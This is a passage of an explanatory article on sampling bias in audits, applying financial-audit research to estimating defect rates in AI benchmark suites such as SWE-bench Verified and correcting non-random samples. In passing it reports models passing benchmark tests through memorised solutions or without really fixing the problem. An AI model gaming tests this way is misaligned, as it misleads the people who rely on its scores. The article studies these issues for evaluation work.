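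Size and location influenced which items the students picked. *Haphazard Sampling and Selection Bias* (Journal of Accountancy, 2001), the researchers' own summary, reports that larger samples did not differ materially in composition. The table above shows the same pattern, with each new batch skewed the same way as the last. The researchers advised random selection for critical work.

The participants were students, and experienced auditors might do better. But the instruction to ignore size and location is simple, and the students seem to have had trouble following it, which experience may not help. A more serious limit is that the students picked physical items, where reaching for the nearest bin saves effort. The researchers suspected that the same thing happens when people choose from a list but had not tested it.

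*Haphazard Sampling* (2013) summarises three experiments on lists that Hall and four other colleagues later ran. They expected auditors' choices to be influenced by the wish to save effort, the attempt to get a varied sample, and differences in how entries look. The experiments confirmed several differences between haphazard and random samples, and the researchers concluded that haphazard selection may not be a reliable substitute for random selection.

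All three influences can easily arise with AI test records. A list of runs on a screen has a top and a bottom, some entries carry an error mark, and some transcripts take far longer to load. Wanting variety is harder to recognise as a bias because it looks like good practice.

Choosing records for variety can bias an estimate. Suppose a developer has 1,000 records from 50 tasks. Forty tasks ran ten times each, and 2% of their records are defective. The other ten tasks ran 60 times each because engineers restarted them after software crashes, and 12% of their records are defective. The overall defect rate is 8%. An auditor who wants a varied sample picks one record from every task. Four-fifths of that sample comes from the tasks with the lower defect rate, although those tasks produced two-fifths of the records, so the auditor should expect a rate of about 4%. Picking two records from every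 task doubles the sample but leaves the expected rate at 4%.

Picking too many records from one group skews the estimated defect rate only if that group's rate differs from the others'. If all 50 tasks had the same rate, uneven picking would not skew the estimate from the varied sample. The experiments show that people pick unevenly, but auditors have to estimate the size of the resulting error from the records they are auditing.

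### What audit firms do about it

Haphazard selection is common in financial auditing. Five of the six large firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed allow it for tests of controls, although three respondents said their firms prefer random or systematic selection. An earlier survey of auditors' sampling practices, by Hall, Hunton and Pierce (2002), is not usable evidence because Martin's *Statistical Sampling Bibliography* lists it as retracted.

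Some firms require a larger sample, as a penalty, when auditors pick items by hand. Christensen and colleagues found this penalty at only one of five firms for tests of controls, and at three of six for tests of account balances and transactions. For firms that impose one, the AICPA's guide suggests increasing the sample by 10% to 50%.

The penalty can reduce the risk of wrongly approving a set of records, though it can't make the sample representative. Suppose an auditor plans to check 59 records and pass the set if none is defective. If 5% of the records are defective, a random sample of that size would wrongly pass the set 4.8% of the time. But if the auditor's habits make each defective record only two-thirds as likely to be picked as each sound one, the risk rises to about 13%. A 50% penalty increases the sample to 89 records, which brings the risk back down to 4.6%.

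The extra records provide a safety margin here only if the auditor still claims a limit of 5%. An auditor who puts 89 clean records into the formula and reports an upper limit of 3.3% has no margin left. The size of the margin is also a guess. A 10% penalty is enough for an auditor who picks defective records about nine-tenths as often as sound ones, but nobody knows the actual ratio for a particular auditor and set of records.

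### The regulators' view

Auditing standards allow haphazard selection if the auditor makes no statistical claim from it. Under the British version of the international standard, auditors who pick by hand should avoid conscious bias and predictability, such as skipping items that are hard to find or always taking the first entry on a page. The experiments suggest a weakness in this instruction, because people trying to be fair can still favour large or conveniently placed items without noticing.

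The Financial Reporting Council, which supervises auditors in the UK, reviewed the methods of seven large firms in its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*. The review also covers working papers from eight inspections in 2022/23 and earlier inspection findings. In several cases, the form for calculating the sample size listed the selection method as "Random" when the team had picked items by hand. Some of these teams may then have projected errors inaccurately, and some did not properly consider bias. In multiple cases, teams gave no reason for picking by hand when they could clearly have drawn a random sample.

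Eight inspections can't show how common the mislabelling is, but the finding still matters to readers of audit reports, because the word "random" may describe what the auditor intended rather than what the auditor did. An AI auditor can remove the doubt by publishing the list of record numbers, the program that drew the sample, and the seed, which is the starting value that lets others repeat the draw.

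The FRC wants firms to encourage random selection wherever feasible, but it did not call for a ban on haphazard selection. All seven firms agreed to consider changing their guidance to make random selection the preferred method. According to the FRC, haphazard selection was most useful when companies could not supply their transactions electronically. Most now can, which makes random selection much simpler.

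The FRC mentions one remaining use for picking items by hand. In a stock count, the auditor picks goods from the warehouse floor and looks for them in the company's records to find goods that the records omit, and there may be no other list to draw from. An auditor of AI tests has a similar task when looking for runs missing from the developer's index. If the runs left files on a server, the auditor can list the files and draw from them at random, but if the only traces are scattered messages and notes, picking by hand may be the best available method.

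### How good is the case for picking by hand?

The usual defence of non-statistical sampling is cost. In its guidance for tax audits, the New Mexico Taxation and Revenue Department (2023) says that the choice between statistical and non-statistical sampling is a matter of cost, and that statistical methods usually need more training and time. Evidence for the point about training comes from the FRC, which reports that one firm dropped attribute sampling from its methods after internal reviews raised too many concerns about how well its teams applied it.

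The New Mexico department makes this argument but still selects its items at random. It saves effort by using fixed sample sizes of 250 and 500 instead of calculating a size for each audit, which simplifies planning and evaluation without anyone picking items by hand. It accepts that these standard sizes are usually somewhat larger than necessary. Christensen and colleagues point out that a spreadsheet makes a random draw straightforward. For test records that already exist as numbered files, the draw takes a line of code.

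A random sample is slower to check per record because it includes long and difficult records. Suppose an easy transcript takes ten minutes to check and an average one takes forty. The 100 random records that would typically be as accurate as the 2,000 easy records in the first example would take about 67 hours to check, while the easy records would take about 333 hours, or five times as long.

The argument from cost is stronger when the budget is small. If an auditor can check only 50 of the 10,000 records, a random sample would have a typical error of about 4.2 points. A hand-picked sample with a bias of 3 points would have a typical error of about 4.7, because most of the error in both samples comes from chance. A moderate bias therefore adds little error to estimates from samples of the size that financial auditors often use. However, the auditor can calculate the likely error of a random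 sample but has no way to know whether the bias of a hand-picked one is 3 points or 15.

Auditors also defend hand-picking items by saying they know where the risks are. An experienced reviewer may know that one task has a fragile scoring program or that one server drops files, and ignoring this would be wasteful. The firms in the FRC's review can use such knowledge without biasing the sample. Their methods allow auditors to test selected key items, typically those with high values or signs of fraud, and then to sample from the rest. The auditor learns the key items' defect rate by checking them, and can draw a conclusion about the rest if that sample is random.

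The quality of the judgement still matters, and the FRC found little documentation of it. Inspectors rarely saw a recorded reason for choosing the key items. The reasons they did see were generally thresholds, such as half of performance materiality (an amount of error that auditors use in planning their tests), with no explanation of why half was the right level. In one review, the team understood its population well, selected items by risk and documented why. Following that example, an auditor of AI tests would write down the reason for selecting each record before opening it, so that a reader could judge whether the auditor used knowledge of the risks or looked for easy cases.

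A hand-picked sample is hardest to fault when the auditor makes no numerical claim. Someone who reads 60 transcripts to learn what kinds of defect occur doesn't need to know how common each kind is. Financial auditors, though, usually use the sample to estimate the error in the whole population. Every firm in the FRC's review had a method for making this projection. All the firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed generally require it for tests of account balances and transactions, and all of them also use haphazard selection in those tests. The FRC warns that errors projected from a haphazard sample are less likely to represent the error rate in the whole population.

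If an AI audit report mentions five defects in 60 hand-picked records, many readers will conclude that about 8% of all the records are defective. The auditor has shown that at least five records are defective and can describe what is wrong with them, but has no basis for the 8%. The auditor should state this next to the count.

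## What does the defect rate among failed or flagged tasks say about the whole suite?

Many audits of AI evaluation suites start with the tasks that models fail. A model can fail because it lacks the skill or because the task is broken, so failed tasks are a good first place to look for broken ones. But they are a targeted sample, and their defect rate is usually far higher than that of the whole suite.

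### Why failures are rich in defects

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 tasks in a suite have broken tests that reject correct solutions. A model fails 95% of those tasks and 15% of the other 900.

| Invented figures | Failed | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

An auditor who reads all 230 failed tasks will find that 41% are broken. The rate for the whole suite is only 10%, because fewer than 1% of the passed tasks are broken.

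The size of this enrichment depends on two failure rates. If *p* is the suite's defect rate, *a* the share of broken tasks that the model fails and *b* the share of sound tasks that it fails, the ratio of broken to sound tasks among the failures is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

Here the suite has one broken task for every nine sound ones, and the model is 6.3 times as likely to fail a broken task as a sound one. The failed tasks therefore include 0.70 broken tasks for every sound one, so 41% of them are broken.

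A better model fails fewer sound tasks, so broken tasks make up a larger share of its failures. The table holds the suite and the 95% fixed and varies only the model's skill on sound tasks.

| Sound tasks the model fails | Failed tasks | Broken share of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 635 | 15% |
| 15% | 230 | 41% |
| 5% | 140 | 68% |
| 1% | 104 | 91% |

The same suite can therefore produce almost any defect rate among failures, and two such rates are hard to compare unless they come from the same model. (Suites whose makers admit only questions that models fail, such as Humanity's Last Exam, are enriched before any audit begins.)

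To get from the failures to the whole suite, an auditor has to add up both parts:

$$p=w\,p_{\text{failed}}+(1-w)\,p_{\text{passed}}$$

where *w* is the share of tasks that the model failed. In the example, the failures contribute 0.23 × 41.3%, or 9.5 points, and the passes contribute the other half a point. An audit of failures measures everything in this equation except the defect rate among passed tasks. The auditor has to assume a value for it, check some passed tasks, or leave it open.

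### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a suite of 500 coding tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI released it in 2024 as a cleaned version of the older SWE-bench, and OpenAI's developers and competitors used it widely. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit meant to determine whether the models or the suite caused the remaining failures.

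OpenAI ran its reasoning model o3 on the tasks 64 times and picked the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each one, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

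In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the solution. One task asks for a change to pylint, a program that checks Python code, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that calls the function something else fails. In another 26, the tests were too wide and checked for features the description left out. One of these tasks comes from a code change that fixed three separate problems in sympy, a mathematics library. The description covers only one of the problems, but the tests cover all three. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

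The 59.4% defect rate applies only to tasks that gave o3 trouble, and the rate for the whole suite could be much lower. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16.4% of the suite would be defective. In that case, the audit would still have found a 59.4% defect rate, because o3 would have had trouble with all 82 defective tasks and 13% of the 418 sound ones.

### Worst-case bounds

The 16.4% is the lowest rate the audit allows, provided that the reviewers were right about the 138 tasks. The highest follows from the opposite assumption, that all 362 unread tasks are defective. That would make 444 defective tasks out of 500, or 88.8%. In general, if an auditor checks *n* of *N* tasks and finds *d* defects, the suite's defect rate lies within these worst-case bounds:

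$$\frac{d}{N}\;\le\;p\;\le\;\frac{d+(N-n)}{N}$$

The bounds hold for any sample, however the auditor chose it, and they have no confidence level because they don't rely on probability. But they can be wide, because their width always equals the share of tasks that nobody checked. For SWE-bench Verified that share is 72.4%, so the bounds are 72.4 percentage points wide regardless of how many defects the reviewers found.

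Although these bounds are wide, the lower one supports OpenAI's decision to stop reporting scores on the suite and to advise other developers to do the same. Whatever the other 362 tasks are like, the defect rate is at least 16.4%, more than three times a tolerable rate of 5%. OpenAI also had evidence that models had seen the tasks in training. The same audit could not have cleared the suite, because the upper bound would have been 72.4% even if the audit had found no defects. Showing that a suite is sound requires checking the tasks that models pass.

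The true rate is unlikely to be near 88.8%. The 362 tasks are the ones o3 solved consistently, and a model rarely passes tests that reject correct solutions, though it may if it has memorized the original solution. OpenAI found that its later model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the web framework Django, and implemented it. An auditor who had selected tasks by GPT-5.2's failures would have missed the broken tasks it solved this way. Some of the 362 may also be broken tasks that escaped the audit for the same reason, if o3 had memorized solutions too.

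A small random sample would have narrowed the bounds far more than this kind of argument can. If OpenAI had also drawn 59 of the 362 tasks at random and found them all sound, it could have concluded with 95% confidence that at most 16 of the 362 were defective, using the hypergeometric calculation for small populations. Adding the 82 known defects gives at most 98 out of 500.

| Evidence about the other 362 tasks | Lowest rate for the suite | Highest rate for the suite |
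|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4% | 88.8% |
| 59 drawn at random, none defective | 16.4% | 19.6% (95% confidence) |
| 59 drawn at random, three defective | 17.0% | about 25% (95% confidence) |

With six engineers reviewing each task, the extra sample would have taken 354 reviews, compared with at least 828 for the 138 tasks. OpenAI could have reduced the upper figure from 88.8% to about 20% with less than half as many reviews as it had already done.

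### The random sample of 2024

When OpenAI made the suite, it drew 1,699 tasks at random from the test set of the original SWE-bench and had 93 Python developers review them, three to a task (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Each reviewer rated the description and the tests from 0 to 3, where 2 or more meant that the task should be removed. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings, so a single objection was enough to remove a task. Reviewers objected to the description in 38.3% of tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. Counting other faults as well, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the sample.

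The 1,699 tasks were chosen at random, so 68.3% is an estimate of the defect rate in the entire original test set, with a sampling error of about 2 points either way. The definition of a defect was strict, and OpenAI called the filtering "likely to be overzealous". This affects how to interpret the figure, but it still applies to the whole test set.

The defect rate before the cleaning, 68.3%, is best compared with the rate for all 500 tasks after it, which is at least 16.4% and, if the tasks o3 solved are mostly sound, not much higher. The 59.4% found in the later audit covers only tasks that o3 struggled with, so it doesn't show that the cleaning achieved little. Even the comparison with the rate for all 500 tasks is rough, because the two audits defined defects differently.

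OpenAI chose the 500 tasks from the roughly 539 that survived the review. It included as many as it could of the tasks that would take a developer more than an hour, and filled the remaining places at random. The suite is therefore not quite a random subset of the surviving tasks, but it contains over 90% of them, so the preference for long tasks can't have changed its composition much.

### Scaling up from failures

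Some auditors go beyond bounds and scale the defect rate among failures up to the whole suite. *UGMathBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a suite of 5,062 undergraduate mathematics problems, each in three versions with different numbers. The best model tested, OpenAI's o1-mini, solved all three versions of 56.3% of the problems. The researchers drew 100 of the remaining problems at random and read all 300 versions. They judged 19 versions to be bad questions, mostly because the problem had an overly complex layout, such as a long table, or used a variable defined only in an earlier problem.

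They estimate that about 2.7% of the suite is bad. They don't print the calculation, but multiplying 6.3% (19 out of 300) by the 43.7% of problems that o1-mini did not fully solve gives 2.8%. This uses the equation for the two parts of a suite and sets the defect rate to zero among the problems that o1-mini solved.

Assuming zero is reasonable for this kind of defect, because a model can hardly solve three versions of a problem whose variables are undefined. Xu and colleagues also report that no model solved the bad questions. Zero would be a poor assumption for other defects, such as a problem so simple or so badly scored that a wrong method always gives the expected answer. The 2.7% is therefore an estimate of the share of problems that are unsolvable as written.

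The estimate is less precise than a sample of 300 suggests. The three versions of a problem share the same text, so if one refers to an undefined variable, the others probably do too. The 19 bad versions may come from as few as seven problems. For seven defects in 100 random draws, the usual 95% interval runs from about 3% to 14%, which corresponds to between 1% and 6% of the suite.

The same method gave a much less reliable result for SWE-bench Verified. In June 2025, eight months before OpenAI published its audit, Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found 85 tasks that none of the five best systems on the suite's leaderboard had solved. They read 40 of these and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If that rate holds for all 85, about 6% of the suite is invalid. They then assumed the same defect rate for tasks that only one or two of the five systems had solved,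 which brought the total to 10%. They put the overall rate between 5% and 10%.

OpenAI's audit later found 82 defective tasks, so if its reviewers were right, the rate is at least 16.4%. Sampling error in the 40 tasks can't explain this, because even if all 85 unsolved tasks had been invalid, they would have made up only 17% of the suite. Part of the gap must come from what the reviewers counted as a defect or noticed, and part may come from the tasks that three or more systems had solved, for which Brand and Denain in effect assumed a rate of zero. They judged the 40 tasks strictly to err on the high side, but strictness about failed tasks doesn't account for defects among the others.

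The research group Epoch AI, which published Brand and Denain's analysis, still cites the estimate despite the evidence against it. Its current page on the suite, *SWE-bench Verified*, carries the label "Flawed" but gives an error rate of 5% to 10%.

### The 445 unflagged tasks of SWE-Bench Pro

After giving up SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro and then audited it too. This audit began with an automated filter run over all 731 public tasks, rather than with one model's failures as the Verified audit had. The filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.

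OpenAI reviewed the 286 tasks twice. In one review, AI agents with access to the project's code examined each task several times. They could run the tests and check whether nearby files clarified a vague instruction. A researcher then read the agents' summaries, made the final judgements, and found 200 broken tasks. In the other review, five engineers judged each task and found 249 broken. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the suite is broken.

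The two counts are 70% and 87% of the flagged tasks, so the filter was good at picking out broken tasks. OpenAI divided the counts by all 731 tasks, which gives 27.4% and 34.1%, and its figure of about 30% lies between the two. This avoids treating the rate among flagged tasks as the rate for the suite, but it counts all 445 unflagged tasks as sound, and OpenAI reports no review of any of them. The next table shows how the result changes if some of them are broken.

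| Unflagged tasks that are broken | Whole suite, by the agents' count | Whole suite, by the engineers' count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| 5% | 30.4% | 37.1% |
| 10% | 33.4% | 40.2% |
| All (worst case) | 88.2% | 94.9% |

Each additional percentage point of broken tasks among the 445 unflagged tasks raises the rate for the suite by 0.6 points. A rate of 5% or 10% among them is plausible, because no one has tested the filter on the tasks it let through. At 10%, the filter would still have caught 85% of the broken tasks, by the engineers' count. The 70% and 87% figures don't help to choose between the rows, because they measure only how often the flagged tasks were broken.

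Even the lowest figure in the table is too high for a suite that informs safety decisions, so OpenAI's decision to withdraw its recommendation doesn't depend on the answer. The answer does matter to anyone who plans to repair the suite by deleting the broken tasks that OpenAI found. If 10% of the unflagged tasks are broken, about 45 broken tasks would remain in a suite of 482, a defect rate of 9%, and people might well believe the new version has no defects.

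An audit of only the tasks that a top-scoring model failed would have missed at least 105 of the 249 tasks the engineers counted as broken. OpenAI reports that the best models reached 80.3% on the 731 tasks, and a model with that score passes 587 and fails 144. Even if all 144 failed tasks were broken, the other 105 broken tasks would be among those the model passed.

Overly lenient tests can explain some of those passes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the suite, or about 69 tasks. That leaves at least 36 tasks that the model passed despite some other fault, such as tests that demand an unstated detail. The model may have guessed the detail, inferred it from the surrounding code or remembered it. OpenAI's earlier check found some memorised solutions on SWE-Bench Pro, though far fewer than on SWE-bench Verified.

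### Tests that accept wrong solutions

A test that checks too little makes a model less likely to fail, so tasks with such tests mostly end up among the passes. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 tasks in the invented suite have tests that reject correct solutions, as before, and another 100 have tests so lenient that models fail only 2% of them. Models still fail 15% of the 800 sound tasks.

| Invented figures | Failed | Passed |
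|---|---|---|
| Tests too strict | 95 | 5 |
| Tests too lenient | 2 | 98 |
| Sound | 120 | 680 |
| Total | 217 | 783 |

Overly strict and overly lenient tests are equally common in this suite, but an auditor who reads only the 217 failures finds 95 strict tests and two lenient ones. The auditor would naturally conclude that the suite is often too hard and hardly ever too easy. If the auditor then repairs only the tests found to be faulty, scores will rise, and the 98 lenient tasks among the passes will still inflate them. This does the most harm in a suite that measures safe behaviour, where inflated scores hide risks.

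The two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro differed most on lenient tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the suite and the agents in 4.1%. Part of the gap may come from tasks with several faults, which the two groups could have classified differently. But if AI reviewers do tend to overlook lenient tests, the automated filter may have overlooked some too, and those would be among the 445 unflagged tasks.

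Finding lenient tests requires reading solutions that passed. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied such solutions in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to 95 of the suite's 500 tasks, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Of these solutions, 265 had passed the suite's tests.

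Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. After adjusting for this baseline, METR concluded that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

This doesn't mean that half of the tests are defective, because many of the rejections concerned code quality, such as poor style or a failure to follow the project's conventions, which the tests weren't designed to measure. The suite is at fault only where a maintainer found that the solution didn't fix the problem or damaged other code, and both happened. When METR compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the newer model passed many more tests but also produced more solutions that passed without fixing the problem. An audit of failures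 couldn't include any of these cases. METR's study also has limits, since it covers only three projects whose maintainers answered an email, and the maintainers had no automated tests to help them.

METR reviewed solutions that passed the tests and, for its main result, assumed that every solution that failed the tests was wrong. It checked this assumption on 31 failed solutions to 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid solution. This looks hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure of 59.4%. Chance alone doesn't explain the difference, because one defective task in a random sample of 27 would put the upper limit on the defect rate at about 16%.

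The two figures measure different things, however. OpenAI's reviewers asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while the maintainers judged whether a particular rejected solution was correct. A model can fail an unfair test with a solution that is also wrong. The failures also came from different sources. One of METR's five models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failed 65 of the 95 tasks, and a weak model's failures include a larger share of sound tasks, as in the first row of the earlier table on model skill. METR's question is the relevant one for correcting a score, because an unfair test changes the score only when it rejects a correct solution.

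### Audits of disagreements

Other audits select items on which two automatic graders give different verdicts. If both graders answer only "correct" or "incorrect", one of them must be wrong on every selected item, so disagreements yield even more grader errors per item than failures do. The sample excludes items that both graders get wrong.

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, audited Omni-MATH, a suite of 4,428 competition mathematics problems. Cleaning left 4,181 problems with an exact answer. They had GPT-5's solutions graded by two AI models, GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge, a grader trained by the suite's makers. The graders disagreed on 338 solutions, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these. In 14 cases they found a fault in the problem itself, usually a wrong or incomplete answer key. Leaving those aside, Omni-Judge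 was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements, mostly because it failed to recognize that two expressions were equal.

The 96.4% covers only cases where the two graders disagreed and the problem was sound, so it is not Omni-Judge's error rate on the whole suite. With the faulty problems included, Omni-Judge was wrong in about 86 of the 100 cases. If these are typical of all 338 disagreements, it made about 290 errors, which is 7% of the 4,181 solutions. This estimate leaves out any solutions that both graders misjudged, because the 100 cases contain no information about those. A 7% error rate is still serious. On this suite, replacing Omni-Judge with GPT-5 mini raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 83.4% to 89.9% and moved it from third place to first.

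Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, compared the verdicts of an AI detector called Jev with the labels in 44 suites that test for failures such as deception or compliance with harmful requests. They read cases where Jev confidently contradicted the label and found defective labels in three suites. In four more, the label depended on information that Jev did not have. One of the defective suites is meant to measure whether a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, but its label records only whether the answer was correct. That fault is in the scoring rule, so it affects the whole suite, and a few cases were enough to reveal it without knowing how common the disagreements were.

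Guo and colleagues could measure error rates on StrongREJECT, a suite on harmful requests, because it comes with human judgements of 1,360 responses. Jev and the suite's usual AI grader disagreed on 116 of them, and the human judges sided with Jev in 49% of those cases. An auditor with only the 116 would find the usual grader wrong about half the time, but those errors amount to about 4% of all 1,360 responses. The full set of human labels also let Guo and colleagues count the responses that both graders got wrong. With those included, the two were about equally good, with agreement with the human judges of 0.809 for Jev and 0.811 for the usual grader, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

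Graders can often make the same error on faulty problems, because they rely on the same answer key. Omni-MATH contains 61 problems that originally came with a picture, which is often missing from the suite. For 28 of them, GPT-5 replied that it lacked the information to solve the problem, and Ballon and colleagues confirmed this. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies as incorrect, and Omni-Judge marked 27 of them as incorrect. An auditor who read only the cases where the graders disagreed would have found one of these 28 problems. To learn that there were more, the auditor would have needed to sample the cases where the graders agreed.

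## Can weighting or modelling repair a non-random sample?

Auditors often inherit a sample that nobody drew at random, such as the records a colleague has already read. Survey statisticians have the same problem with online polls and have developed several corrections for it. These corrections use features the auditor knows for every record, such as its length or how it was scored, to adjust for differences between the sample and the population. They work well only if those features explain why some records ended up in the sample and others didn't.

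### Post-stratification

Suppose a developer has 1,000 test records, 700 scored by a program and 300 by people. An auditor checks 100 that were easy to open.

| Invented figures | All records | Checked | Defects found | Defect rate found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program-scored | 700 | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Human-scored | 300 | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 17 | 17% |

The raw rate is 17%, but human-scored records make up 80% of the sample and only 30% of the population. Post-stratification multiplies the rate found in each group, *p̂<sub>g</sub>*, by the group's share of the population, *W<sub>g</sub>*, and adds the results:

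$$\hat p=\sum_g W_g\,\hat p_g$$

Here that is 0.7 × 5% plus 0.3 × 20%, or 9.5%.

The correction reduces precision somewhat. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, roughly what 64 randomly sampled records would give. Most of that error comes from the 20 program-scored records. One more defect among them would raise the estimate by 3.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for one more among the human-scored records.

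Post-stratification becomes impractical with many features. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 groups, and 100 checked records would leave most of them empty. The other methods use statistical models to avoid this problem.

### Selection weights

The auditor checked 20 of the 700 program-scored records, so each of them stands for 35 records. Each checked human-scored record stands for 3.75. The 17 defects, 1 program-scored and 16 human-scored, therefore represent 35 + 60 = 95 defects among the 1,000 records, or 9.5% again.

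With more features, the auditor can fit a model, usually a logistic regression, that estimates each record's probability of being checked. Let *A* be the set of checked records, *y<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if record *i* is defective and 0 if not, and *π̂<sub>i</sub>* be the estimated probability. Weighting each record by the inverse of that probability gives:

$$\hat p_{\text{weighted}}=\frac{\sum_{i\in A} y_i/\hat\pi_i}{\sum_{i\in A} 1/\hat\pi_i}$$

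The checked records alone can't show how likely a record was to be checked. The auditor also needs the features of the unchecked ones, which an index may list. If it doesn't, the auditor can draw a random reference sample and note the features of those records without judging whether they are defective. Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, fit the model by maximising

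$$\sum_{i\in A}\log\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i}+\sum_{i\in B} d_i\log(1-\pi_i)$$

where *B* is the reference sample and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the number of records in the population that reference record *i* stands for. The second sum estimates a total over the whole population.

Chen and colleagues warn against the common shortcut of pooling the two samples and estimating the probability that a pooled record came from the convenience sample. Suppose the reference sample contains 70 program-scored and 30 human-scored records. In the pool, 20 of 90 program-scored records and 80 of 110 human-scored records come from the convenience sample. Weighting by the inverses of these shares, 4.5 and 1.4, gives an estimate of 13% instead of 9.5%. The formula above recovers the correct probabilities, 20/700 and 80/300.

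### Outcome models

An outcome model estimates how likely a record is to be defective, given its features. The auditor fits the model to the checked records, applies it to all *N* records in the population and averages the predictions:

$$\hat p_{\text{model}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat m(x_i)$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the set of features of record *i*, and *m̂* is the fitted model. In the example, the model predicts a defect rate of 5% for each program-scored record and 20% for each human-scored one, and these predictions again add up to 95 defects. If the auditor knows the features only for a reference sample, the auditor averages the predictions over that sample, counting each record *d<sub>i</sub>* times. Chen and colleagues also describe sample matching, which gives each reference record the result of the most similar checked record.

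### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator starts with the outcome model's predictions and uses the selection weights to correct them:

$$\hat p_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat m(x_i)+\sum_{i\in A}\frac{y_i-\hat m(x_i)}{\hat\pi_i}\right]$$

The second sum measures how wrong the predictions were for the checked records and scales those errors up to the population. In large samples, the estimate is right if either of the two models is right.

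Suppose the outcome model ignores the scoring method and predicts 17% for every record, or 170 defects in total. For the 20 checked program-scored records, it predicts 3.4 defects, but there is only one. That error of −2.4, multiplied by the weight of 35, takes 84 off the total. For the 80 checked human-scored records, it predicts 13.6 defects, but there are 16, which adds 2.4 × 3.75, or 9. The corrected total is 170 − 84 + 9 = 95 defects, or 9.5% of records, despite the poor predictions.

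If the outcome model is good but the auditor wrongly gives every record a weight of 10, the estimate is again 9.5%, because the predictions match the number of defects in both groups and there is no error to scale up. If both models are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 17%.

In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) apply the method to human ratings of AI outputs. Raters may differ from the system's real users, and some may refuse to rate offensive content. The researchers prompt an AI model to rate each output as a person with certain characteristics would, and use its rating as an input to the outcome model. In tests on three partly or wholly simulated datasets, their confidence intervals stayed reliable under stronger selection bias than the intervals from two established methods, which assume that missing ratings are unrelated to the rater or the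 content.

### Two conditions

All four methods depend on the same two conditions.

Every kind of record must have had some chance of being checked. If the auditor's software couldn't open any record of a crashed run, no weight can make the other records represent those runs. An outcome model would still produce a prediction for them, but only from runs that didn't crash. A very small chance also causes problems because it produces very large weights. If the auditor had checked only two of the 700 program-scored records, each would stand for 350, and a single defect would add 35 points to the estimate.

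The other condition is that, among records with the same recorded features, whether the auditor checked a record is unrelated to whether it is defective. Statisticians call selection that meets this condition "ignorable", a term Chen and colleagues consider unfortunate because the analyst still has to account for the selection. More flexible models still require both conditions. *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025), for example, uses machine learning to estimate the weights but assumes both.

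Suppose the second condition fails in the example because the auditor skipped the longest human-scored transcripts, which had the most defects. The 80 checked records then have a defect rate of 20%, but the rate among all 300 human-scored records is 40%. The population contains 35 + 120 = 155 defects, so the true rate is 15.5%. All four methods still give 9.5%. Even the doubly robust estimator is wrong, because neither of its models includes length, although both fit the recorded features perfectly.

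The raw rate of 17% is much closer to the truth than the weighted rate. The sample contained too many human-scored records, which raised the raw rate, and too few bad records, which lowered it. Weighting removed only the upward error. If the index lists each transcript's length, the auditor can add that length to the models, and the condition may then hold.

### How much bias the corrections remove

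Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples*, simulated surveys in which a person's answer affected whether they took part. About 500 people from a population of 20,000 took part in each survey. They compared the raw result with three standard corrections that used a reference sample of 1,000. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true share of people who would answer yes.

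| Method | "Yes" makes people less likely to take part | "Yes" makes people more likely to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sample | −51% | +16% |
| Outcome model | −19% | +36% |
| Selection weights | −22% | +36% |
| Doubly robust | −20% | +35% |

The corrections removed about 60% of the bias when people who would say yes were less likely to take part, but more than doubled it when those people were more likely to take part. In the second case, as in the audit example, two errors had partly cancelled out, and the corrections removed only one of them. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a change in the estimate after weighting brings it closer to the truth.

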